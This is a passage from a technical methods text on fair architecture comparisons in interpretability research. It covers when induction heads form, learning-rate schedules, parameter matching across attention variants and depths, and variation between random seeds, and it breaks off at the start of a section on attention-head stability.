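The claim that emergence does not depend on model size matters most for comparing architectures. The regression showed no sign of an effect of size, with a coefficient of −0.003 and a p-value of 0.97. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.130 to 0.125. Over the 140-fold range from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, that interval is consistent with the number of updates falling by almost half or rising by about 85 per cent. I would use the result to dismiss large effects of size, but not to predict that a 24-layer model will form its heads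 at the same update as a 2-layer one.

Aoyama and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0005 for every model they trained themselves, whatever its depth, width or batch size. The size result therefore comes largely from a fixed-setting comparison, and a difference in tuning regret could have cancelled out an effect of depth. If larger batches work best with a higher rate, as in the experiments of Seo and colleagues, 0.0005 may also have suited the batch of 512 less well, and retuning might make its heads form earlier.

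Timings at large batches are also less precise than they appear in the table. After 100 million tokens, the checkpoints are 100 million tokens apart, so the figure of 426 million is interpolated between two of them. Dating a circuit's formation more precisely would need closely spaced checkpoints around the predicted point.

The equation has no term for the data, but the data can determine whether heads form at all. When Aoyama and colleagues selected passages so that fewer contained a repeated pair of tokens, the heads started to form at about the same time but grew more slowly. In artificial text with few or unreliable repetitions, the heads did not form during the run. A comparison on unusual data therefore needs its own pilot run to find when the heads form.

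### Longer contexts can speed up or delay formation

In the equation above, a longer context reduces the number of updates. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for a synthetic task in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They proved that the time until an induction head emerges in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the context length.

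Their model reads a list of items, each followed by its label, and then has to give the label of one of them. It has two attention-only layers with one head each, and keeps the output of each layer in separate dimensions instead of adding it to the residual stream. They showed that if training starts from zero weights and gradients are averaged over the whole data distribution, the weights can change along only 19 directions. In their experiments, the weights grew large along only three of these directions, which together form an induction head.

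When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three parameters to change, the head formed slightly sooner, so it did not need the other 16 to change. The quadratic result assumes this three-parameter version and continuous training at a constant learning rate. Time here corresponds to updates, not tokens.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. In ordinary text, a longer context supplies more tokens and more repeated pairs per update. In the simplified model, the gradient is already exact, so extra tokens cannot improve it. The loss also covers only the final answer, so a longer list mainly adds items that the head must learn to ignore. Aoyama and colleagues offer a similar explanation for another study that found later emergence on a recall task. They also saw signs in their own runs that very long contexts might delay the heads' formation. If so, their equation would hold only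 below some context length.

This matters for recall tasks such as MQAR, in which researchers often increase the sequence length until a model fails. Suppose the circuit takes 1,000 updates to form with 64-token sequences, and this number grows with the square of the sequence length. It would take 16,000 updates with 256 tokens and 64,000 with 512. If every run stops after 10,000 updates, the model succeeds up to about 200 tokens and fails beyond that. This would look like a memory limit, but it would be entirely due to the number of updates. Another architecture with the same final ability would appear to have a larger memory if it formed the circuit faster.

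### Rankings that change during training

Seo and colleagues trained the same hybrid designs for 2,000 and for 20,000 updates, or about 16 million and 164 million tokens. They searched for the learning rate at both lengths, although more coarsely for the long runs. The table compares the training loss of two 16-layer designs at the best rate found. One alternates Mamba blocks with combined blocks, and the other uses only combined blocks:

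| Width | Updates | Alternating | Combined only | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2,000 | 4.202 | 4.387 | Alternating by 0.185 |
| 256 | 20,000 | 3.741 | 3.514 | Combined by 0.227 |
| 512 | 2,000 | 4.240 | 4.255 | Alternating by 0.015 |
| 512 | 20,000 | 3.317 | 3.270 | Combined by 0.047 |
| 1,024 | 2,000 | 4.145 | 4.083 | Combined by 0.062 |
| 1,024 | 20,000 | 3.171 | 3.191 | Alternating by 0.020 |

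The ranking reverses at every width, but only the reversal at width 256 is convincing. In the short runs, the standard deviation of the loss across seeds averaged about 1.2 per cent, or 0.05 nats, which is as large as most of the gaps at other widths. Both gaps at width 256 are several times larger. Each design used its own best learning rate from the search, so a poorly chosen rate is unlikely to explain that reversal.

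Training length can also hide an effect of width. After 2,000 updates, the alternating design's loss was 0.038 nats lower at width 256 than at width 512. After 20,000 updates, the wider model's loss was lower by 0.42 nats. A researcher who ran only the short experiment might have concluded that doubling the width did not help.

A third comparison seems to show the same thing for depth, but its short and long runs differed in more than length. Seo and colleagues built small versions of Nemotron-H, a production model that combines Mamba-2 layers with a few attention layers. At width 256, the 32-layer version was 0.23 nats worse than the 16-layer version after 2,000 updates and 0.23 nats better after 20,000. The short runs used ordinary attention, while the long runs used grouped-query attention, in which several heads share their keys and values. The warmup and the best learning rate also differed.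 Deeper models may well start worse and end better, but these runs cannot show that training length caused the reversal.

Short runs also miss late failures. Under standard parameterization, Seo and colleagues tried three deliberately high learning rates at three widths. Depending on the design, 67 to 78 per cent of the runs diverged within 2,000 updates, and every run diverged within 20,000. A learning rate that looks safe in a short pilot may therefore fail in the full experiment.

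### The learning-rate schedule has to match the run

Most training runs change the learning rate as they go. It rises during a short warmup and then decays, often along a cosine curve:

$$\eta(t) = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the number of updates since the warmup and $T$ is the planned length of the decay. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run was therefore trained differently from a model whose run ended at that point. Halfway through the decay, the long run's learning rate is still half its peak, while the shorter run's has reached zero.

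The difference affects the loss because each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient. Take the model with one weight and loss $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$ again, and add noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each gradient. At a constant learning rate the weight never settles at zero but keeps jumping around it, and its average loss levels off at

$$\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2(2-\eta h)}$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and a rate of 0.2, this is 0.056 for model A with $h = 1$, and 0.25 for model B with $h = 8$. Once the rate falls to 0.02, both losses are about 0.005. B is worse by 0.19 before the decay, but the gap almost vanishes after it. An unfinished schedule can penalize one architecture more than another, even if both would end at the same loss.

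The ranking of learning rates can also change during training. In the 20,000-update runs of Seo and colleagues at width 256, a nominal rate of 0.3 led from about update 3,000 to update 14,000, and then 1.0 overtook it. A decaying schedule would produce this pattern, because the higher rate learns faster but adds more noise until it has decayed late in the run.

To compare two architectures at several token budgets, a researcher can train each architecture separately for every budget, with a learning-rate decay that ends when the run does. It takes less compute to train each architecture once at a constant learning rate and branch off a short decay at each budget.

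A learning-rate decay that ends with the run can, however, prevent a late circuit from forming. With a batch of 512 and a context of 1,024, the fitted equation predicts induction heads at 407 million tokens, but they might never form in a run of 450 million. The prediction comes from models trained for a billion tokens, where a cosine decay to zero would still leave the learning rate at about 65 per cent of its peak when the heads appear. The same decay over 450 million tokens would leave it at about 2 per cent. A test for the circuit should run for several times the predicted number of tokens, so that the rate is still high when formation begins.

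Warmup raises the same issue at the start of the run. Aoyama and colleagues used 1 per cent of each run for warmup, which is about 610 updates with a batch size of 16 but only 19 with a batch size of 512. With a fixed warmup of 1,000 updates, the large-batch model would have reached the point at which the circuit was predicted to form, about 780 updates, before the learning rate peaked.

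## What to hold equal: parameters, feed-forward width and attention variants

A two-layer transformer usually has more parameters than a one-layer transformer, and larger models tend to predict text better whatever their shape. Researchers who compare architectures therefore often resize one model to match the other's parameter count. But this means shrinking another part of the model to make room for an added layer, or enlarging another part to make up for an attention mechanism with fewer parameters. The models then differ in two ways, and the second difference can affect their behaviour, their circuits and their best training settings.

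### Where the parameters are

In a layer of width $d$, the attention part normally has four $d \times d$ matrices, one each for queries, keys, values and the output. The feed-forward part has one matrix that expands each vector from $d$ numbers to $d_{\text{ff}}$ and another that brings it back to $d$. Writing $r = d_{\text{ff}}/d$ for the FFN ratio and ignoring a few small terms, the layer has

$$4d^2 + 2rd^2$$

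parameters. At the usual ratio of $r = 4$ this comes to $12d^2$, two thirds of it in the feed-forward part.

Many recent models use a gated feed-forward part, which has a third matrix. Two matrices each produce a vector of length $d_{\text{ff}}$, the model multiplies these vectors element by element, and the last matrix maps the product back to width $d$. The feed-forward part then has $3\,d\,d_{\text{ff}}$ parameters, so keeping $r = 4$ would enlarge the layer from $12d^2$ to $16d^2$. Designers commonly avoid this by cutting $d_{\text{ff}}$ to two thirds of its usual value, or $\tfrac{8}{3}d$, which restores the total of $12d^2$. For a width of 3,072, this gives a feed-forward width of 8,192. Some models deviate from this ratio. For example, Index-1.9B, a small language model from Bilibili, has a width of 2,048 and a feed-forward width of 5,888, which makes each layer about 5 per cent larger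 than $12d^2$.

The embeddings come on top of the layers, in one table for the input and another of the same size for the output, although some models use the same table for both. With 16 layers, a width of 512 and two tables of 50,257 tokens, the counts are

$$16 \times 12 \times 512^2 \approx 50.3 \text{ million}, \qquad 2 \times 50{,}257 \times 512 \approx 51.5 \text{ million}$$

so the tables hold about half of the 102 million parameters. This is the 16-layer model from Fahim and Karim's study of depth. Their 24-layer model has 25 per cent more parameters in total but 50 per cent more in its layers.

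"The same number of parameters" can therefore mean the same total or the same number outside the embeddings. Suppose a researcher wants a wider, shallower model to compare with the 16-layer one:

| Width | Layers at equal non-embedding count | Layers at equal total |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 16 | 16 |
| 768 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| 1,024 | 4 | none |

At width 1,024, the two tables exceed 102 million parameters, so no layers fit. At width 768, the 16-layer model is compared with a model that has either seven layers or only three or four, depending on the rule. The problem is largest in small models with full-sized vocabularies, which are common in interpretability work. Giving the toy model a small vocabulary mostly removes the problem.

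### What changes along with the attention mechanism

In ordinary multi-head attention, each head computes its own queries, keys and values. When a model generates text, it has to reload the keys and values of all earlier tokens for every new token, which is slow. *Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, 2019) proposed multi-query attention, in which each head keeps its own queries but all heads share one set of keys and values. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp et al., 2023) introduced an intermediate design, grouped-query attention, in which each group of heads shares one set.

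With $h$ heads of size $d_h$ and $g$ sets of keys and values, the attention part has

$$2\,d\,d_h\,(h + g)$$

parameters. Multi-head attention has $g = h$, and multi-query attention has $g = 1$, which removes almost half of the attention parameters when there are many heads.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention*, compared these designs with several newer ones in models of 2.9 billion parameters. All three models below have 24 layers, a width of 3,072 and 24 heads of size 128. Liu and colleagues took the multi-head model as the reference and widened the gated feed-forward part of the others until the totals matched:

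| Attention | Sets of keys and values | Feed-forward width | Attention parameters per layer | Feed-forward parameters per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 24 | 8,192 | 37.7 million | 75.5 million |
| Grouped-query | 6 | 9,728 | 23.6 million | 89.7 million |
| Multi-query | 1 | 10,152 | 19.7 million | 93.6 million |

Each layer has about 113.2 million parameters, but the feed-forward part is 19 per cent larger in the grouped-query model than in the multi-head model, and 24 per cent larger in the multi-query model. The experiment therefore compares separate keys and values against shared keys and values plus a wider feed-forward part.

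Multi-head attention had the lowest average perplexity (the exponential of the average loss in nats) over seven text datasets, at 13.86, compared with 14.14 for grouped-query and 14.31 for multi-query attention. If a wider feed-forward part helps, then sharing keys and values raised perplexity by more than these gaps suggest, because the extra width offset some of the increase.

Initialization affected the gap more than this reasoning accounts for. The models above were trained with the last matrix of each attention and feed-forward part initialized to zero. When Liu and colleagues used small random values instead, multi-head attention scored 14.09 and grouped-query attention 14.16, so the gap shrank from 0.28 to 0.07. Starting from zero helped multi-head attention by 0.23 and grouped-query attention by only 0.03. The gap also depends on the test data, since the two designs scored almost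 the same under both initializations on held-out text from the training dataset. All variants used the same peak learning rate, and equal parameter counts don't guarantee that one rate suits them all.

Another experiment in the same paper shows how compensation can make a result hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues doubled the number of query heads in the grouped-query model from 24 to 48 and cut the feed-forward width from 9,728 to 7,680 to compensate. Perplexity rose slightly, from 14.14 to 14.21, and they conclude that doubling the heads brings no measurable improvement. The result supports a narrower conclusion, that the 24 extra heads helped no more than the 21 per cent of feed-forward width they replaced. The extra heads might well have helped if the feed-forward width had stayed the same.

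In the other experiment, they added a gate to the attention output and cut the feed-forward width to 8,704 to compensate. Perplexity fell to 13.81 even though the feed-forward part was smaller, so extra feed-forward width cannot explain the improvement. An improvement despite such a cut is good evidence for the added component, but a worse result could come from either the component or the cut.

### How the practice began

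Shazeer used the same kind of compensation in the paper that introduced multi-query attention. In a translation model with six encoder layers and six decoder layers, he widened the feed-forward part by 33 per cent, from 4,096 to 5,440, when using multi-query attention. In a six-layer language model with the same model width and number of heads, he widened it by 11 per cent, from 8,192 to 9,088.

The two increases differ because the models have different ratios of attention parts to feed-forward parts. Sharing keys and values saves about 1.84 million parameters in each attention part, enough for 896 extra feed-forward units at this width. The language model has one attention part for each feed-forward part, so each feed-forward part gains 896 units. In the translation model, each decoder layer has a second attention part that attends to the source sentence, so there are three attention parts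 for every two feed-forward parts, and each feed-forward part gains 1,344 units. Two papers can therefore both report a "parameter-matched" test of multi-query attention while adding quite different numbers of feed-forward units.

Shazeer's other variants help separate the two changes. He also reduced the keys and values by using fewer or smaller heads, again widening the feed-forward part to keep the total parameter count equal. One variant had a single head of size 128, so it stored as much per token as multi-query attention but had one set of queries instead of eight. Its language-model perplexity was 31.2, against 30.2 for multi-query attention and 29.9 for the multi-head baseline. The single-head model did worse even though its feed-forward part was wider still, at 9,984. Most of the loss from going down to one head therefore seems to come from losing the separate queries rather than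 the separate keys and values.

Each head in a multi-query model can still form its own attention pattern, but all heads must match their queries against the same keys. This matters for circuit explanations because an induction head needs keys that represent the previous token. In the grouped-query model of Liu and colleagues, three other heads would have to use those keys too. Comparing perplexity in parameter-matched models does not show whether this sharing makes induction heads rarer or slower to form.

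Some evidence also suggests that attention and feed-forward parameters are not interchangeable. *One Wide Feedforward is All You Need* (2023) reports that, in translation models, sharing attention weights across layers significantly reduced accuracy, while feed-forward weights were more redundant. If the same is true of the model under study, moving parameters from attention to the feed-forward part keeps the count equal but replaces less redundant weights with more redundant ones.

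Ainslie and colleagues avoided resizing the model for a new training run. They instead converted trained multi-head models to shared keys and values, then continued training with 5 per cent of the original compute. The resulting grouped-query models came close to multi-head quality. If a converted model still had its induction heads, that would show that shared keys can support the circuit, but not that a model with shared keys would learn it from scratch, since the heads may have formed before the conversion.

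### Paying for depth with feed-forward width

In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) tested whether deeper models are better at compositional generalization, which means combining familiar words and structures in new ways. For example, a model that has seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence has to interpret it as an object. To separate the effect of depth from that of size, they built three classes of models, with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters, and varied the number of layers within each class.

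The width and the attention part of each layer stayed the same, and the feed-forward width absorbed the difference. Since the width is fixed, so are the embeddings, and the models match in both total and non-embedding parameters. If a baseline has $n_0$ layers and an FFN ratio of $r_0$, a model with $n$ layers must satisfy

$$n(4 + 2r) = n_0(4 + 2r_0), \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{n_0}{n}(r_0 + 2) - 2$$

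(Petty and colleagues use "feed-forward ratio" for the inverse, $d/d_{\text{ff}}$, which is normally 1/4.) Applied to a hypothetical baseline of 12 layers and a ratio of 4, the rule gives these models:

| Layers | FFN ratio | Attention's share of layer parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 3% |
| 2 | 34 | 6% |
| 6 | 10 | 17% |
| 12 | 4 | 33% |
| 24 | 1 | 67% |
| 36 | 0 | 100% |

Feed-forward width falls by about half from one layer to two, and at 36 layers no feed-forward part remains. Petty and colleagues argue that keeping the attention mechanism identical rules out a confound between depth and attention capacity. This holds for each layer but not for the whole model, because every added layer brings a full set of heads. The two-layer model has twice as many heads as the one-layer model, so the difference in their scores could come from applying the layers in sequence or simply from having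 more heads.

The rule can also shift the best learning rate, for the same reason that changing the width does. Going from 12 layers to 1 gives the last feed-forward matrix 17.5 times as many inputs, so a single learning rate for all weights and depths would suit the shallowest models badly, even though the residual stream stays the same width.

Petty and colleagues trained every model on about 131 billion tokens of web text and report averages over five runs. The best depth was 5 layers in the smallest class, 12 in the middle one and 24 in the largest. One-layer models did much worse, with perplexities 1.59, 1.86 and 1.99 times the best in their class. Most of the improvement came from the first few layers. Performance began to decline once the feed-forward width fell below the model width, which would happen beyond 24 layers in the hypothetical family above.

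The decline in the deepest models is thus partly due to the matching rule. Petty and colleagues link it to the feed-forward block, which loses information when it projects a vector into fewer dimensions. If they had narrowed the whole model instead, the feed-forward block could have stayed four times as wide as the residual stream at any depth. The best depth in such an experiment depends on how the experiment offsets the parameters added by extra layers, so it is not a general optimum.

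Petty and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on four tests of compositional generalization. Deeper models generally did better, but accuracy stopped rising at 4 to 6 layers on one test and at 2 to 4 layers on two others. Results varied more on the fourth test, which involves turning active sentences into passive ones. When they split two of the tests by type of generalization, depth mainly helped with familiar words in new roles. Even deep models in the largest size class systematically failed on new sentence structures.

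Deeper models had also become better language models before fine-tuning, which could by itself explain their higher accuracy. To check this, Petty and colleagues fine-tuned each deeper model from the earlier checkpoint at which its perplexity matched a shallow model's final perplexity. The deeper models still generalized better. The advantage also remained when they compared models at points in fine-tuning with equal loss on familiar kinds of sentences. This is a good check because it matches the models on what they can already do, which equal parameter counts don't guarantee. Overall language-modelling skill is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the results don't show whether the cause is layers in sequence or the larger number of heads.

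### Paying for depth with the width of the model

The other common method is to narrow the whole model as it gets deeper. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, used this method to choose the shape of Index-1.9B. They trained a 36-layer model and a wider 9-layer model, each with 1.01 billion non-embedding parameters and the same number of arithmetic operations. The deeper model had a consistently higher average score across six benchmarks, so they gave the final model 36 layers.

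The paper does not give the two widths, but the formula $12d^2$ implies about 1,530 and 3,060. The vocabulary has about 65,000 tokens, so separate input and output embedding tables would add roughly 200 million parameters to the deep model and 400 million to the wide one. The deep model would then have won with about 14 per cent fewer parameters in total. Matching the totals would have meant shrinking the wide model, so the choice to count parameters with or without embeddings is unlikely to explain the result.

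Training settings could explain some of the 36-layer model's advantage over the 9-layer model. Li and colleagues do not state the learning rate for either model, or the number of runs. In a separate experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model, raising the peak learning rate from 0.0002 to 0.0005 gave a clear and lasting advantage, so the choice of rate matters at this scale. The 36-layer model is also half as wide, which narrows the residual stream and probably changes the number or size of the attention heads. The comparison is reasonable evidence that 36 layers beat 9 under this recipe, but it can't show that the benefit comes from a mechanism that needs many layers.

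Still, very shallow models did worse in both studies, even though Petty and colleagues took the parameters for extra layers from the feed-forward part and Li and colleagues took them from every part of the model. If these reductions explained the results, a wide feed-forward part would have to be harmful in one study and a wide model in the other. The point at which depth stops helping is much less certain, and Li and colleagues say they have not established it.

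### One parameter count, two results

The choice of dimension can decide whether an architecture appears able to do a task at all. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained models to copy a string of tokens after a marker. A transformer with 12 layers and a width of 1,024 has about 150 million parameters, while a Mamba model of the same shape has only 80 million. They enlarged Mamba to match in two ways:

| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
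|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

Whether a researcher matched a transformer's parameter count by doubling Mamba's depth or by increasing its width would determine whether they reported that Mamba cannot copy or that the two are equally good. Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that matching parameters by making state-space models deeper is misguided, and that each architecture should grow in the dimension that suits it.

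If the size of the state in each layer is proportional to the width, the deep Mamba has about 45 per cent more state in total than the wide one, because it has twice as many layers. Copying needs a large state to hold the string, but a shortage of total state would not then explain why the deep model copied worse. The wide model may have done better because each of its layers has a larger state, or the deep model may have been harder to train. Mamba succeeded at copying only within a narrow range of learning rates, and the table gives no spread between runs, so the 16 per cent should not count as a measured limit of deep Mamba models.

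Researchers who follow the advice to scale each architecture in the dimension that suits it best can fairly compare what the architectures can achieve with 150 million parameters, provided they try equally many shapes for each one. They can't easily isolate the effect of a single feature this way, because the chosen models may differ in depth, width and mechanism all at once.

### Choosing the match for a circuit claim

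For a claim that a circuit needs two attention layers *in sequence*, the best control is a one-layer model that contains the same parts side by side. If the two-layer model has $h$ heads and a feed-forward width of $d_{\text{ff}}$ in each layer, the control has $2h$ heads of the same size and a feed-forward width of $2d_{\text{ff}}$ in its only layer. Its count is

$$2 \times 4d^2 + 2 \times 2rd^2$$

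which is exactly that of the two-layer model. The residual width, embeddings, head size and total number of heads match too. The main thing the control lacks is the ability of later parts to read the output of earlier ones, which is what the circuit explanation says is necessary. In the small models of Olsson and colleagues, this would mean comparing two layers of 12 heads with one layer of 24. The wider layer still needs its own learning-rate search.

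Sometimes the evidence makes exact matching unnecessary. In the recall experiments of Okpekpe and Orvieto, two-layer attention of width 64 solved every setting, while one-layer attention failed even at width 2,048. With the same FFN ratio, the parameters in the layers are proportional to the number of layers times the squared width, so the failing model had

$$\frac{1 \times 2{,}048^2}{2 \times 64^2} = 512$$

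times as many. A shortage of parameters cannot explain its failure. This comparison is stronger than a matched one would be, because the mismatch favours the model that lost.

To test a claim about attention design, such as whether sharing keys prevents induction heads from forming, researchers should compare models with the same number of query heads and the same feed-forward width. The model with shared keys will then be smaller. In the configuration of Liu and colleagues, a grouped-query layer with the original feed-forward width of 8,192 has 12.5 per cent fewer parameters than the multi-head layer. Researchers should therefore also train the grouped-query version with a feed-forward width of 9,728, which matches the multi-head layer's parameter count.

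Models are harder to match when the claim is about width, because almost every matrix grows with $d$. Suppose a researcher doubles the residual width from 512 to 1,024, with the number and size of the heads fixed, to test whether the residual stream is too narrow for a circuit. Keeping the layer's parameter count equal would mean cutting the feed-forward width from 2,048 to 512, which could itself harm the model. It is better to keep the feed-forward width fixed too, let the parameter count double, and add a narrow model with more feed-forward units to measure the effect of extra parameters without extra residual width. If the claim is about efficiency rather than a mechanism, total parameters or compute may be the right thing to match, even if the sizes of individual components then differ.

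Using two rules helps because each rule leaves a different alternative explanation open. If the grouped-query model has weaker induction heads at equal feed-forward width, its smaller size might be responsible. If it has weaker heads at equal total parameters, the wider feed-forward part might be responsible, for instance by lowering the loss in other ways so that the model has less to gain from induction. When the heads are weaker under both rules, neither explanation covers both results, and the shared keys become the simplest explanation. When the two rules give different results, as they did for Mamba on copying, the outcome depends on the resizing, and the researcher should report both.

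However, the two comparisons are not independent. They can agree simply because both use the same badly chosen learning rate or the same short training length.

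## Variation between random seeds

A comparison of two architectures can be misleading if a researcher trains each only once, even if she has tuned both, matched their parameter counts and trained them for long enough. Training uses random numbers, which a program generates from a starting number called the seed. A different seed produces a different trained model, and two runs of one architecture can differ as much as two architectures do.

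### Where the variation comes from

The seed sets the initial weights and the order in which the model sees the training examples. Most studies change both at once, so their results don't show which matters more. A researcher can separate the two by giving each its own seed and training every combination of, say, four initializations and four data orders. If runs with the same initialization resemble each other whatever the data order, initialization is the main source of variation. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Dodge and colleagues on fine-tuning language models, which concluded that the two contribute equally.

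The test adds variation of its own. If a model's true accuracy is $p$, its measured accuracy on $n$ independent test examples has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The variance that a researcher observes across seeds is therefore roughly

$$s^2_{\text{observed}} \approx \sigma^2_{\text{training}} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

More test examples shrink only the last term. To pin down the average over training runs, she needs more runs.

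Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained an eight-layer transformer with about one million parameters to retrieve a value planted somewhere in a sequence. They used three seeds and tested each model on 128 sequences at every length. At 96 tokens, the training length, accuracy averaged 32.0 per cent with a standard deviation of 3.9 points across seeds. Test sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so there is no sign that the three models differed in accuracy. At 768 tokens, accuracy averaged 26.3 per cent with a standard deviation of 8.6 points. Test sampling alone would produce about 3.9 points, and subtracting its variance from the total leaves a standard deviation of about 7.7 points due to training.

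Pooling the three models' answers at 768 tokens gives 384 sequences and a 95 per cent interval of about ±4 points, which describes these three models. An interval based on the three runs is about ±21 points and describes the architecture under this training recipe. For this reason, Rizwan and colleagues report the spread across seeds next to the interval within a seed.

Runs with the same seed can still differ. *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* (Babariya, 2026) reports that three runs of a small transformer with the same seed ended at validation losses of 1.97, 1.94 and 2.06. Babariya does not identify the cause, but graphics processors can add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding, and training can amplify these small differences. His first program also drew new validation text at every checkpoint, which can make a slowly improving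 model look as if it has stopped learning. He later scored all models on one fixed set of batches, which makes comparisons more precise because a hard passage then raises every model's loss.

### The shared-seed error

A random seed fixes only a sequence of numbers, which each program assigns to weight matrices of its own shapes. Runs of two architectures with the same seed are therefore not matched, although many researchers treat them as if they were. Suppose the sequence begins 0.3, −1.2, 0.8, 0.5, −0.4. A narrow model that fills a 2 × 2 matrix row by row puts 0.8 at the start of the second row, whereas a wider model with a 3 × 3 matrix puts 0.5 there. The next matrix starts at the fifth number in the narrow model and the tenth in the wide one, and corresponding weights differ from then on. Two models of equal width but different depth may start with the same weights in their first layers,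 but their gradients differ from the first step because the layers above are different.

Whether sharing a seed helps depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two models' random deviations:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A \sigma_B$$

If each architecture's loss has a standard deviation of 0.03 nats across seeds and the correlation $\rho$ between the two losses is zero, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.042 nats. Using the same data order for both runs, which is possible for any pair of architectures, may make $\rho$ somewhat positive, but using the same seed number to initialize the weights does not.

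Zhao and colleagues note that using the same seed for every model size is standard practice, although the resulting initializations have no meaningful relation to each other. They trained transformers of different sizes to count from one number to another. When every size used seed 93, accuracy jumped abruptly between two sizes, but with seed 205 it rose smoothly. A researcher who used only one seed would therefore have reported an effect of size that depended on which seed they chose, even with the same architectures, data and hyperparameters.

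A single run per architecture also gives no estimate of the spread across seeds, because the usual formula for sample variance divides by the number of runs minus one, which is zero for a single run. Fahim and Karim's single-seed study of critical depth has this problem.

### Gaps larger and smaller than the noise

Babariya removed skip connections, the additions that put a block's output back into the residual stream. In one version he removed the skip connection around each feed-forward part, and in another the one around each attention part. Removing these connections leaves every weight matrix the same shape, so one seed can give all versions the same initial weights.

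Earlier runs with 124 million parameters had left the result unclear. The version that kept only the attention skip had reached losses of 4.899, 7.586 and 5.967, and a model with no skips at all ended near 7.7. Depending on the run, keeping the attention skip helped a great deal or not at all. Babariya then trained each version with the same five seeds in one software and hardware environment:

| Skip connections kept | Mean loss | Standard deviation | Range |
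|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4.577 | 0.012 | 4.560–4.592 |
| Attention only | 6.037 | 0.355 | 5.662–6.508 |
| Feed-forward only | 7.569 | 0.001 | 7.568–7.570 |

The worst attention-only run beat the best feed-forward-only run by 1.060. If the two versions were equivalent, the chance of such a complete separation in either direction would be 2 in 252, or 0.8 per cent. Repeating the runs established the direction of the gap, and matching their seeds added almost nothing. With standard deviations of 0.355 and 0.001, the formula above puts the standard deviation of the difference between 0.354 and 0.356, whatever the correlation.

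The spread across seeds still understates how much these losses can change. An earlier model with both skips, trained in another environment, reached a loss of 3.263, 1.3 lower than the new average and far outside the new range. At 10 million parameters, eight seeds of the attention-only version gave an average of 1.580 with a standard deviation of 0.003, while three seeds on other hardware gave 2.289, 3.354 and 2.130. Babariya could not explain the discrepancy and compares only runs from the same sweep. All versions in a sweep also shared one set of hyperparameters, so five seeds cannot show how much of the gap is tuning regret.

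Rizwan and colleagues compared four attention designs on an internal measurement called sink mass, which varied more between seeds of one design than between the designs' averages. Sink mass is the average share of attention that goes to the first token. It measures the attention sink, a pattern in which heads with no useful token to attend to put much of their attention on the first one. The three seeds for ordinary softmax attention gave 0.455, 0.089 and 0.405, while the averages for the four designs ranged from 0.183 to 0.316.

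One of those designs adds a gate that lets a head output nothing. The gate had nearly removed the sink in a model with 15 billion parameters, and in the small models it lowered the average from 0.316 to 0.261. The standard error of that difference is about 0.15, almost three times the difference, so Rizwan and colleagues rightly call the comparison inconclusive. They also found that the gates were still mostly open after the short training run, so the small models may not have been a fair test of the mechanism.

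The spread depended on the training objective. Training the ordinary model only on the final answer, instead of on every token, gave sink masses of 0.051, 0.046 and 0.050 in the three runs, with nearly the same accuracy as before. The standard deviation fell from 0.198 to 0.003 without any change to the architecture. An estimate of seed noise from one experiment may therefore be badly wrong for another that uses a different loss.

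Using few seeds also makes it hard to tell whether a difference between designs has disappeared. In *Three-Phase Transformer*, Abu Ayyash (2026) divided the residual stream into groups of dimensions and normalized each group separately. Using one group worked better than using three in models with 5.5 million parameters, but at 123 million the two were statistically indistinguishable over three seeds. The difference may have vanished with size, or three seeds may have been too few to detect it.

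### The same score from a different circuit

Rizwan and colleagues found that three models with nearly the same accuracy had very different attention patterns, so similar scores do not mean that models reached them in the same way.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on strings of nested brackets, in which each closing bracket matches the most recent unclosed opening bracket. Usually the second layer's head attended almost entirely to the matching bracket. In harder versions of the task, blocking that connection lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by about 1.4. The main text describes this mechanism as stable across seeds, but an appendix reports one seed for which the model reached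 comparable accuracy with the first layer's head specialized instead.

Models trained from different seeds also solved a simple grammar task in different ways. The task required a verb to agree with its subject, and all four models scored between 99.2 and 99.4 per cent. When Sharma and colleagues blocked the second layer's connection to the subject, three of the models fell to chance. In the fourth, part of the information passed through the first layer, and accuracy collapsed only when they blocked both layers.

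A researcher who trained one model of each architecture and looked for the circuit only in the second layer could get a seed like these and wrongly report that an architecture lacks the circuit. She could not detect the problem from the spread in accuracy, which was only 0.2 points in the grammar task. She has to repeat the internal measurement in every run and look for the circuit outside the second layer too.

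### How reproducible attention heads are

The largest study of this question is by Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 24 configurations (with 2, 4 or 8 layers) 50 times each and two versions of the 12-layer GPT-2 small five times each.

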